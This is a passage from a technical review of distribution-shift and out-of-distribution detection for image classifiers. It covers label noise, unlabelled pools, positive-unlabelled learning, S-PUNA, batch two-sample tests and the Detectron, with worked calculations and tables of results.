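1. The labels are correct.
2. The set contains no out-of-distribution examples, such as foxes labelled "dog".
3. The set covers the ordinary variation in conditions, such as photos taken at night as well as by day.

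A set can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, and each failure affects logit-based and feature-based detectors differently.

### What each failure does to a detector

Wrong labels make a classifier less confident about ordinary images. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The prediction that minimises cross-entropy then gives the correct class 60% and each of the others about 4.4%, so even a typical photo has an MSP of 0.6. Large networks also tend to memorise wrong labels, which makes their confidence less predictable.

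Wrong labels can harm a Mahalanobis detector even if the features stay the same. Suppose one feature has a mean of −3 for dogs and 3 for cats, with a variance of 1 in each class. An odd image at 0 has a squared distance of 9 from either class, and a typical dog at −3 has a distance of 0 from the dog class. Swapping 20% of the labels moves the means to −1.8 and 1.8 and raises the variance to 6.76. The odd image's squared distance is now 0.48 and the typical dog's is 0.21, so the gap between them has shrunk from 9 to 0.27. The nearest-neighbour score does not use labels, so wrong labels can harm it only by changing the features the network learns.

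Out-of-distribution examples in the training set make the detector more likely to accept similar examples. If the set contains foxes labelled "dog", the classifier learns to give foxes a large dog logit. A few such images affect a nearest-neighbour detector more than a Mahalanobis detector, because about k similar foxes are enough for the nearest-neighbour detector to accept a new one.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) notes that real training sets contain both mislabelled images of known classes and images of no known class. To tell them apart, it compares two predictions for the same image, which usually agree for a mislabelled image of a dog and disagree for an object outside the classes. But they may also disagree for a dog in strange lighting, so this kind of cleaning could remove some of the variation that a detector needs in its training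 data.

If the training set lacks ordinary variation, it gives the detector no evidence that the missing conditions are ordinary. For example, if all the training photos were taken in daytime, a nearest-neighbour detector is likely to flag a photo of a dog at night, because no stored image is close to it. A logit-based detector may accept the same photo if the classifier works well on dark images.

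Whether an image is contamination or ordinary variation can depend on the system's purpose. Gabetni and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 87.5% after training on clean images and 81.4% when 75% of the training images were corrupted. Removing the images that their detector flagged raised accuracy to 85.8%. But the corrupted images had correct labels. Removing them makes sense if the system will receive only sharp photos, but it could make the classifier worse if the system must also classify blurred ones.

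### Twenty detectors on 396 classifiers

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with four clean label sets, six with real errors from human labelling or web scraping, and twelve with artificial errors. Some of the real errors came from CIFAR-10, where three crowd workers labelled each image. Taking the majority vote left 9% of the labels wrong, and choosing the worst of the three left 40% wrong. For each real set, they made one artificial set with the same error rate spread uniformly over the classes, and another with the same pattern of confusion between classes.

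They trained three types of network three times each on each of the 22 label sets and saved two versions from every run, which gave 396 classifiers. They took the median AUROC over seven sets of new classes. All test labels were correct.

When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all models and methods fell by more than 5%. The table shows the best AUROC, in percent, that selected detectors reached with any of the networks. GRAM takes the correlations between activations at several depths of the network and compares them with the range seen in each training class. Clothing1M is a set of clothing photos from shopping websites, and 38% of its original labels are wrong.

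| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform errors | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Energy score | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| ViM | 95.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
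| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

Detectors that measure distance between features performed best. However, these figures are best-case because they use the best network for each detector, which a builder could not pick without examples of new classes. The choice of network matters a lot for GRAM, which did well with a ResNet-18 but often fell below 50% with the other two types of network.

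Much of the loss came from images of known classes that the classifier misclassified. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how well each detector separated these images from new classes. For MSP, the median AUROC was about 50%, however accurate the classifier was. Only four methods had a median of at least 60%: GRAM, ViM, Mahalanobis distance and a version of it that combines several layers.

This explains why MSP's results follow accuracy so closely. The overall AUROC is again an average over correctly classified and misclassified images, weighted by accuracy. If a detector separates correctly classified images from new classes with an AUROC of 90%, and misclassified images from new classes with an AUROC of 50%, its overall AUROC falls from 88% at 95% accuracy to 74% at 60% accuracy, although it is no worse on either group. If the task were failure detection, MSP's low scores for misclassified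 images would be correct.

The pattern of errors also mattered. At the same error rate, real errors generally harmed detection less than artificial ones, and uniform errors harmed it most, even though classification accuracy was similar. The researchers suggest that the network can stay confident about the rest of the data when errors cluster in certain classes or confusing images, but becomes less confident about everything when errors are uniform.

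They found that stopping training early, at the point of best accuracy on clean validation images, improved detection for almost every method. Mahalanobis distance worked better when they computed the class means from the large, badly labelled training set than from a small, correctly labelled validation set, even when more than 30% of the training labels were wrong.

The seven test sets contain only new classes, and most look very different from the training images. The study therefore doesn't measure how wrong labels affect the detection of blur or a new camera.

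### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Training methods designed for wrong labels can restore most of a classifier's accuracy without restoring its ability to detect new classes. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform label errors, RRL reached an accuracy of 95.9%, but the energy score separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 54.2%. PSSCL had almost the same accuracy, 96.4%, but an AUROC of 91.3%.

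One method, DivideMix, made fewer classification errors when trained on wrong labels than in the clean-label comparison, but the AUROC for separating those errors from new classes fell from about 71% to about 50%. Most of the results come from single training runs. The pattern also did not appear on Food-101N, a set of food photos with real label errors, where RRL had both the best accuracy and the best detection.

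Mao and colleagues also tried adding artificial outliers near the class boundaries during training. When they did this with PSSCL on CIFAR-10 with human label errors, the AUROC on very different images rose from 82.6% to 96.2% in one test, and accuracy improved slightly. Improvements were less consistent on the more similar CIFAR-100 images.

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) proposes NOODLE, a method that tries to correct the features as well as the predictions. NOODLE learns how often each class receives each wrong label and adjusts the loss accordingly. It also splits each feature vector into a part within K main directions, usually one per class, and a residual, and it penalizes the length of the residual to encourage features that group by class. The table gives FPR95 in percent on CIFAR-10 with uniform label errors, averaged over six sets of new images.

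| Detector | 10% errors | 30% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.4 | 62.6 | 76.1 |
| Energy score | 60.4 | 62.1 | 76.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 54.9 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.7 |
| NOODLE | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 |

The comparison between scores isn't quite fair, because the nearest-neighbour detector used a network trained with a different loss. Results also seem to vary a lot between training runs. With human label errors, the energy score's FPR95 was 56.0% on the set with 9% wrong labels but 47.3% on the set with 40%.

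NOODLE could be a poor choice for detecting covariate shift. It trains the network to keep the features out of directions that do not separate the classes, and a change of camera may show up mainly in those directions, as in the ViM example earlier. Al Azad and Ibrahim tested it only on new classes.

### Unlabelled pools and the search for new classes

Instead of cleaning everything, a builder can keep a small trusted sample and add a pool of unlabelled images from the web or from the system's own use. Bai and colleagues describe such a pool as a mixture of three distributions:

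P_pool = (1 − c − s) · P_ordinary + c · P_shifted + s · P_new,

where c is the share of changed images from known classes and s is the share of images from new classes. Nobody knows which part an image came from. Methods for finding new classes therefore have to assume something about the shifted part.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that it hardly differs from the ordinary part. They noticed that a common benchmark treated all of Tiny-ImageNet as new to a CIFAR-10 classifier, although about 15% of its test images show CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs of six breeds. When they counted these images as known, the energy score's FPR95 rose from 1.56% to 50.6%.

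A rough calculation suggests that the detector had mostly learned to tell the datasets apart. If both test sets are the same size, the moved images make up about 13% of the known-class images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images must accept at least 62% of the moved ones. A detector that recognised CIFAR-10 perfectly but could not tell one Tiny-ImageNet image from another would accept about 62% of the new classes. The measured rate, 50.6%, is only a little better. The detector's apparent ability to separate the datasets also casts doubt on the claim that the covariate shift is negligible.

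Their own method, UDG, clusters labelled and unlabelled images together by their features. If one labelled class makes up a large enough share of a cluster, UDG gives that label to the cluster's unlabelled images. The remaining unlabelled images serve as the outliers for outlier exposure. For example, if the required share is 80% and a cluster contains 85 labelled dogs and 15 unlabelled images, UDG labels all 15 as dogs. But pencil sketches of dogs might form a separate cluster with no labelled photos, and UDG would then train the network to be unsure about them.

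Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the pool by energy score, using two thresholds set at percentiles of the labelled images' scores. If the thresholds are 3 and 8, an image that scores 9 is assigned to the known classes, one that scores 2 is treated as an outlier, and one that scores 5 is left out of that round of training. Leaving out the doubtful images reduces mistakes, but a sketch of a dog still ends up among the outliers if its energy score is very low.

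### WOODS, SCONE and the cost of shifted images

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, mentioned in the last section, for pools that contain ordinary images and new classes. WOODS trains the detector to accept as little of the pool as possible, while flagging at most a set share of the labelled images, usually 5%, and keeping the classification loss below a set value. If the pool contains no shifted images of known classes, the detector can flag more of the pool within these limits most easily by flagging the new classes.

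WOODS also learns to flag shifted images when the pool contains them, and SCONE adds an energy margin to prevent this. Bai and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 while varying the share of images with added noise in the pool. Images of house numbers made up 10% of every pool. All figures are percentages.

| Noisy images in the pool | WOODS, accuracy on noisy images | SCONE, accuracy on noisy images | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, FPR95 |
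|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 80.7 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 84.7 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 90 | 52.8 | 86.2 | 1.8 | 13.7 |

An ordinary network trained without the pool classified 75.1% of the noisy images correctly. The pool therefore made WOODS much worse at classifying noisy images and SCONE better, but SCONE accepted several times as many house numbers as WOODS. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3% but also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

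The theory behind SCONE assumes that each shifted image is within a distance δ of an ordinary image of the same class. In the two-class version, the logits are g/2 and −g/2, and g changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If every ordinary image is correctly classified and has an energy score above log 2 + Lδ/2, then |g| is greater than Lδ. Moving a distance δ cannot change the sign of g, so the shifted image is also classified correctly.

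The theorem's other conclusion, that the detector will accept the shifted image, is trivial because the detector in the theorem accepts every possible image, including one of a fox. With those two logits, the energy score is log(exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)), which is never below log 2, and the boundary is at zero. The evidence that SCONE can accept noisy dogs while flagging new classes comes from the experiments, in which the pool and the test set contained the same kind of noise and the same kind of new class.

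Later work keeps the three-part mixture but uses it differently. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) adds human labels for selected pool images. Compared with SCONE, this raised accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images by 5.82% and reduced FPR95 by 15.16%. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) handles pools that change over time. All these methods aim to accept shifted images of known classes, so a builder who wants to flag those images needs a different objective.

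### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a two-way classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. For shift detection, the trusted ordinary images are the positive class. Let P⁺ be the distribution of ordinary images, P⁻ that of shifted images, and π the share of ordinary images in the pool. The pool then has the distribution

P_X = π · P⁺ + (1 − π) · P⁻.

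Let f be the classifier, and let ℓ(f(x), +1) and ℓ(f(x), −1) be its loss on an image x when the right answer is "ordinary" or "shifted". Write E₊, E₋ and E_X for averages over P⁺, P⁻ and P_X. The classifier's average loss, or risk, on the pool is

R = π E₊[ℓ(f(x), +1)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(f(x), −1)].

The builder has no labelled shifted images, so the second term seems impossible to calculate. But treating the whole pool as shifted gives

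E_X[ℓ(f(x), −1)] = π E₊[ℓ(f(x), −1)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(f(x), −1)].

Solving for the unknown term and putting it into the formula for R gives

R = π E₊[ℓ(f(x), +1)] + E_X[ℓ(f(x), −1)] − π E₊[ℓ(f(x), −1)].

Every average now uses either trusted images or the whole pool, so no one has to label a shifted image. Suppose π = 0.5, and a rule flags 10% of the trusted images and 45% of the pool. With a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, R = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.15. The rule flags 80% of the shifted images, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%.

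The calculation requires knowing π, the share of the pool that is shifted. A builder who wrongly assumed π = 0.6 would conclude that the rule catches 97.5% of shifted images. The estimate is also imprecise when shifted images are rare. If the flagged share of the pool is off by one percentage point, the estimated detection rate is off by two points when half the pool is shifted, but by 20 points when only 5% is.

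A large network can memorise the data, accepting every trusted image and flagging every image in the pool. The estimated risk is then 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, although a real risk cannot be negative. A method called nnPU prevents this by keeping the estimate for the shifted images from falling below zero.

The derivation also assumes that the trusted images and the ordinary part of the pool have the same distribution. If the pool contains night photos and the trusted images do not, the classifier will learn to flag night photos. It will also learn to flag any new classes in the pool, because the formula has only two groups.

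### How S-PUNA sorts the pool

Gabetni and colleagues' method, S-PUNA, labels pool images directly and does not require the value of π. In the main ImageNet test, it starts with 1,000 trusted images and a pool of 7,000 ordinary and 7,000 shifted ones.

1. **Extract features.** Each image passes through a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. S-PUNA uses the 768 activations from the sixth of its 12 blocks, because middle layers separated the shifts best.
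2. **Choose seeds.** The method ranks pool images by their distance to the nearest trusted images. The closest 30 become the first ordinary images from the pool, and the furthest 30 become the first shifted ones.
3. **Expand both sets.** For each remaining image, the method computes the average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in the shifted set, minus the same average for the ordinary set. An image at distances of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.5. In each round, the 1,500 images with the highest values join the ordinary set and the 1,500 with the lowest join the shifted set.
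4. **Decide when to stop.** After each round, the method checks how evenly the shifted set's features vary in different directions. It stops when this measure, called spectral entropy, falls.
5. **Train a classifier.** A small network with one hidden layer learns from the labels that the expansion assigned, then scores new images.

The spectral entropy is −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, where λᵢ is the share of the shifted set's total variance that lies along its i-th main direction. Two directions with equal shares give an entropy of 0.69, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Ordinary images that enter the shifted set should add variance along the line between the two groups, which concentrates the variance and lowers the entropy.

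Gabetni and colleagues present this as a theorem for normally distributed groups of any shape. It holds when the features of both groups vary equally in all directions, but it's false in general. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in a second, and their means are 3 units apart in the second direction. If 1% of the shifted set is ordinary, the variance in that direction rises from 0.01 to about 0.10. This spreads the variance more evenly, so the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.30, and the expansion would continue under the rule.

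The stopping rule may matter little in practice. Each round uses up 3,000 images, so a pool of 14,000 lasts fewer than five full rounds. Raising the method's tolerance for contamination from 0 to 0.1 also changed none of the reported results.

### Results and what the test measures

On the two near shifts, S-PUNA had an average AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 84.5% for Dist-PU, the best of the other positive-unlabelled methods. When each method caught 95% of shifted images, S-PUNA flagged 9.7% of ordinary ones and Dist-PU flagged 35.1%. The table gives AUROC in percent for each shift and includes the classifier described earlier that was trained on labelled data.

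| Method | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-PU | 77.6 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| S-PUNA | 96.4 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Labelled training | 97.1 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

The final classifier accounts for part of this. Without it, S-PUNA averaged 95.8% on near shifts. The choice of network matters more on ImageNet-V2, where S-PUNA fell to 84.6% with features from a ResNet-50.

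Half the pool was shifted in these tests, which suits a method that adds equal numbers of images to both sets. When only 5% of the pool was shifted, the average AUROC over all four datasets fell from 98.2% to 91.6%, but the best alternative reached only 85.1%. If the pool still held 14,000 images and the step size stayed the same, only 700 images were shifted, so after one round the shifted set would hold 1,530 images, at least 830 of them ordinary. The final classifier can still rank images fairly well because shifted images are much more common in the shifted set than in the ordinary one.

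The seeds are a greater weakness. With 100 seeds on each side instead of 30 or 50, AUROC fell to 72.5% on ImageNet-R and 50.0% on ImageNet-V2. Gabetni and colleagues attribute this to wrong seeds, whose errors spread as the sets grow. Without labelled shifted images, a builder would have trouble noticing the failure or choosing a safe number of seeds.

The researchers tested S-PUNA on images they had left out of its pool, so the final classifier was not simply repeating labels it had assigned. For ImageNet-V2, 7,000 photographs were in the pool and only 3,000 were left for testing. But the shifted test images came from the same dataset as the shifted images in the pool, so the results show how well S-PUNA detects more images from a shift when its pool already contains thousands of them.

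Like the classifier with labelled training, S-PUNA may have learned to recognise how a dataset's files were processed. It separated Tiny-ImageNet images from ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same classes with an AUROC of 99.9%, and Dist-PU did just as well. Tiny-ImageNet's images are only 64 pixels wide, so unless the researchers shrank the ImageNet-V2 photographs in the same way, both methods could have told the two sets apart by sharpness alone.

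Transfer tests give a better idea of how the detector would handle an unexpected change. In the next table, each row names the shifted images in the pool and each column the shifted images in the test. The last row repeats the earlier results for ViM, which uses no pool. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Pool | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | – | 91.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
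| GenImage | 89.7 | – | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.2 | 87.3 | – | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.8 | 56.8 | 71.2 | – |
| None (ViM) | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |

A detector trained on ImageNet-C transfers poorly, averaging 63.6%. Its pool contained noise, blur and other corruptions, and learning to recognise these helped little with generated images. Detectors trained on either ImageNet-V2 or GenImage transfer well to the other, which is surprising because ImageNet-V2 contains real photographs and GenImage contains generated images. The two sets may share some trace of file processing that the original ImageNet photographs lack.

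ViM did better than every transferred detector on drawings and corrupted photographs. The pool was therefore worth collecting for near shifts, even when the test used a different shift. However, a builder who relied on S-PUNA alone would miss many of the far shifts that an ordinary post-hoc score detects.

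## When few examples from the shifted distribution are available

S-PUNA learns from a pool that contains thousands of shifted images, but a hospital that has just installed a new scanner may have only ten. The hospital can test whether one particular scan comes from a changed distribution, or whether the ten scans as a group do. Testing the group is usually much easier, because differences too small to detect in one image add up over several.

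Many papers on "few-shot" detection assume instead that the builder has few images from the training distribution, perhaps one per class, and none from the shifted distribution. Their methods could help a clinic building a classifier for a rare disease, but they give the hospital no way to use its ten new scans.

### The limit for one image

Let P⁺ and P⁻ again be the distributions of ordinary and shifted images, and suppose that both kinds are equally common. A detector accepts some set A of images and flags the rest. It makes a mistake when it flags an ordinary image or accepts a shifted one, so its error rate is

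½ (1 − P⁺(A)) + ½ P⁻(A) = ½ (1 − [P⁺(A) − P⁻(A)]).

Only the difference in square brackets depends on the detector. The largest value of that difference over all sets A is the total variation distance d, so the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − d), the limit that Gabetni and colleagues use. The best detector accepts an image whenever the image is at least as likely under P⁺ as under P⁻.

Suppose 50% of the old scanner's images are sharp, 30% are soft and 20% are grainy, while the new scanner's proportions are 30%, 30% and 40%. A detector that measures only image quality does best by flagging the grainy images. It catches 40% of the new scanner's images and wrongly flags 20% of the old one's, so d is 0.2 and the error rate is 40%.

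A detector that also measured compression might do better. Reducing an image to a single score can lower d but never raise it, so a shift may be detectable even if one score detects it poorly. For example, the energy score's AUROC on ImageNet-V2 was 54.3% in the transformer tests described earlier. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the two means differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, d is 0.06, and the lowest error rate for any threshold on that score is 47%. The labelled classifier did far better on the same images because it used the features directly.

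### How many images a batch needs

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the score on ordinary images, both known from a large validation set. If n new images are independent and nothing has changed, their average score has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the average falls below μ − 1.645σ/√n. If the shift lowers scores by δ standard deviations, the power of the test, meaning the chance that it raises an alarm, is

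power = Φ(δ√n − 1.645),

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For 80% power, the number in brackets must be 0.842, so n = (2.487/δ)². The table applies these formulas to scores of different quality.

| AUROC for single images | Mean difference δ | Lowest error on one image | Power with 10 images | Power with 50 images | Images for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
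| 54.3% | 0.15 | 47% | 12% | 29% | about 265 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 43% | 30% | 81% | 49 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 36% | 76% | over 99% | 12 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 28% | 98% | over 99% | 5 |

A score that is nearly useless for one image can still detect a change when averaged over a few hundred. This is consistent with the limit for single images, which also applies to batches if d measures the overlap between whole batches. At an AUROC of 54.3%, d rises from 0.06 for one image to 0.79 for the average score of 265 images.

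The calculation underestimates how many images the test needs on real batches, for several reasons. For example, if only a tenth of the images come from the new scanner, the average score moves a tenth as far, so the test needs about a hundred times as many. At an AUROC of 80%, that means roughly 440 images instead of five.

Images from one source are also rarely independent. Ten scans of the same patient contain less information than scans of ten patients. If the scores of any two images in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, 50 images provide about as much information as 8.5 independent ones. A test that ignored the correlation would raise false alarms about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Even a test with the correct 5% rate, run daily, produces a false alarm every 20 days on average.

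### Two-sample tests on real images

A two-sample test can compare a new batch with a reference sample from the training distribution without assuming that the data are normally distributed. These tests work poorly when applied directly to thousands of pixels, so researchers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposed using a classifier's predictions to detect shift. This method, black box shift detection, was designed for changes in class frequencies, but its developers noticed that it could sometimes detect covariate shift too. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared it with several alternatives on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using between 10 and 10,000 new images.

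Their best method compares the softmax probabilities of the reference images and the new batch, one class at a time. For "dog", it computes the share of images in each set whose probability is below each possible value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value. With ten classes there are ten tests, so the method reports a shift only if at least one test is significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

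Averaged over all the simulated shifts, this method raised an alarm in 19% of tests with 10 images, 47% with 50 and 70% with 1,000. A classifier trained to distinguish old images from new ones did so in 1%, 11% and 51%. This classifier has to use half the images for training, which leaves few for the test. The next table shows how much the best method's results depended on the change. It gives the percentage of tests that raised an alarm, including tests in which the change affected only 10% or 50% of the images.

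| Change | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong noise | 17 | 53 | 67 | 87 | 100 |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 0 | 23 | 40 | 70 | 93 |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 30 | 70 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| Images of one class removed | 0 | 7 | 7 | 40 | 70 |

The last row is a label shift, not a covariate shift, but the test still detects it given enough images. In another experiment, every new image came from the same class, and some were also rotated, moved or enlarged. The test raised an alarm in 67% of batches of 10 images and all batches of 20. A batch of animal shelter photos that happens to contain only dogs could trigger the same alarm even if the camera hasn't changed.

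Running such a test continuously also adds computation. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that most methods repeat a calculation over the whole reference sample for every new batch, and that they perform worse if they keep only part of that sample.

### Why a detected change may be harmless

A significant result is evidence that two distributions differ, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. With about 26,500 images, the test of average scores would have 80% power to detect a difference of only 0.015 standard deviations. A change that lowers every logit equally, as in the earlier worked example, would also trigger a test based on the energy score without changing any predictions.

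Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real images too. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a circle around each object, and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests for shift detected the change easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even detected a difference, also harmless, between the official training and test sets of MNIST. The training images of the digit 6 lean slightly to the right, while the test images are more open and centred.

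One proposed way to judge whether a shift is harmful is to have a person label the images that a separate classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This reportedly requires labeling only one in 100 to one in 1,000 of the images. But the chosen images are the most unusual ones, so accuracy on them could be lower than on the whole batch. The method also relies on the separate classifier, which did badly with fewer than 100 images, so the method is a poor choice for the hospital with ten scans.

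### What a few labelled examples can establish

The hospital could have an expert label all ten scans. If the classifier gets eight right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the new scanner runs from 44% to 97%, so the classifier could be either nearly useless or excellent. If it gets 80 right out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

Checking for a specific drop in accuracy takes fewer labels than estimating accuracy precisely. If accuracy was 90% on the old scanner, about 70 labelled scans give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. That is far fewer than the 265 unlabelled images needed to detect a near shift with a weak score, and it tests for a loss of accuracy, which is what the hospital cares about. When labels are affordable, measuring accuracy directly may be the better use of effort.

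A threshold set from few examples is also unreliable. If an engineer sets it just high enough to flag all ten new images, the detector will flag about 91% of future images from the new scanner on average, but there is a 5% chance that it will flag fewer than 74%. To be 95% sure of flagging at least 95% of them, the engineer would need 59 examples and a threshold that flags every one. A threshold that high may also flag most ordinary images.

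### The Detectron: testing for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a test that tries to detect harm without labels for the new images. They call a shift harmful if it takes the inputs outside the range to which the classifier can generalise. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a second classifier on the original labelled data, with an extra penalty for agreeing with the deployed classifier on the new batch.
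2. Set aside the new images on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers at most.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of ordinary held-out images. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of these results.

The outline and fur rules from earlier show why this can work. If the deployed classifier uses outlines, a second classifier can use fur and disagree with it about sketches without losing accuracy on photos. The second classifier can disagree much less on new photos from the original source, because a classifier that fits the training data will usually give the same answers as the deployed one.

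The penalty is the cross-entropy between the second classifier's prediction and a target that gives 0% to the class the deployed classifier chose and equal probability to each of the others. With three classes, the penalty is 2.30 if the second classifier gives the chosen class 80% and the others 10% each, and 0.69 if it gives the chosen class 0% and the others 50% each.

The penalty on each new image has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the batch. Disagreeing on all ten images of a batch then counts for 10/11 as much as labeling one training image correctly, so training does not favor sacrificing accuracy on the training data for more disagreement. The theoretical algorithm behind the Detectron achieved this by copying the training set once for every image in it, which would turn 50,000 images into 2.5 billion examples.

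Ginsberg and colleagues tested three changes that lower accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, collected in nearly the same way as the originals. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals. The third dataset contains heart disease records from different health systems. The table gives power in percent at a 5% false-alarm rate, for batches of 10, 20 and 50.

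| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides | Heart records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Ensemble of ordinary classifiers, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
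| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

The entropy version averages the predictions of the deployed classifier and the new ones, then tests whether the averaged predictions are more uncertain on the new batch than on ordinary images. It has the highest power in most columns, although with 10 or 20 images from CIFAR-10.1 it does little better than the ordinary ensemble. Its advantage is largest on the tissue slides, where 10 images are enough to detect the change almost every time.

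On CIFAR-10.1, the entropy version of the Detectron has the same power with 50 images as a test that averages a score with a single-image AUROC of 62%. By the formula above, such a test would have a power of 39% with 10 images and 61% with 20, close to the Detectron's measured 35% and 56%. The Detectron thus seems to get a modest amount of information from each image, while black box shift detection and Mahalanobis distance get almost none.

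Disagreement does not prove that the deployed classifier is wrong. In the example with sketches, the outline rule may be right every time, but the test would still raise an alarm because the fur rule also fits the training photos. Ginsberg and colleagues did find, however, that accuracy on the undisputed images rises as more classifiers join the ensemble, which suggests that the disputed images include many of the mistakes. But all three shifts in their main tests were harmful, so the results don't show how often the Detectron would flag a harmless one, such as the rotated objects.

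The method also needs the labelled training set and a lot of computation. The 100 calibration runs can require up to 500 more classifiers for each batch size, although an engineer can train these in advance, starting from the deployed network. Training for too long makes the classifiers disagree about everything, including ordinary images. If the model type is too simple to represent a second rule that fits the training data, the test may miss a harmful shift.

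*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on the earlier Detectron method because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples.

### One or four training images per class

Liang and colleagues used little training data in their few-shot tests. They adapted CLIP to ImageNet with one or four labelled photographs per class, which still amounts to 1,000 or 4,000 images, and measured how well the adapted model separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The detectors used no shifted images, and they relied on what CLIP had learned from its own much larger training set.

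CoOp learns text prompts as numerical vectors from the labelled photographs. ID-Like also builds artificial outliers from those photographs and learns prompts for images close to the known classes. The table gives AUROC in percent, with and without LogitGap as the score.

| Method | Photos per class | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 1 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
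| CoOp with LogitGap | 1 | 71.1 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| ID-Like | 1 | 75.5 | 88.7 | 75.3 | 79.8 |
| ID-Like with LogitGap | 1 | 77.3 | 90.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| CoOp | 4 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| CoOp with LogitGap | 4 | 71.9 | 80.6 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| ID-Like | 4 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| ID-Like with LogitGap | 4 | 71.2 | 86.3 | 66.8 | 74.8 |

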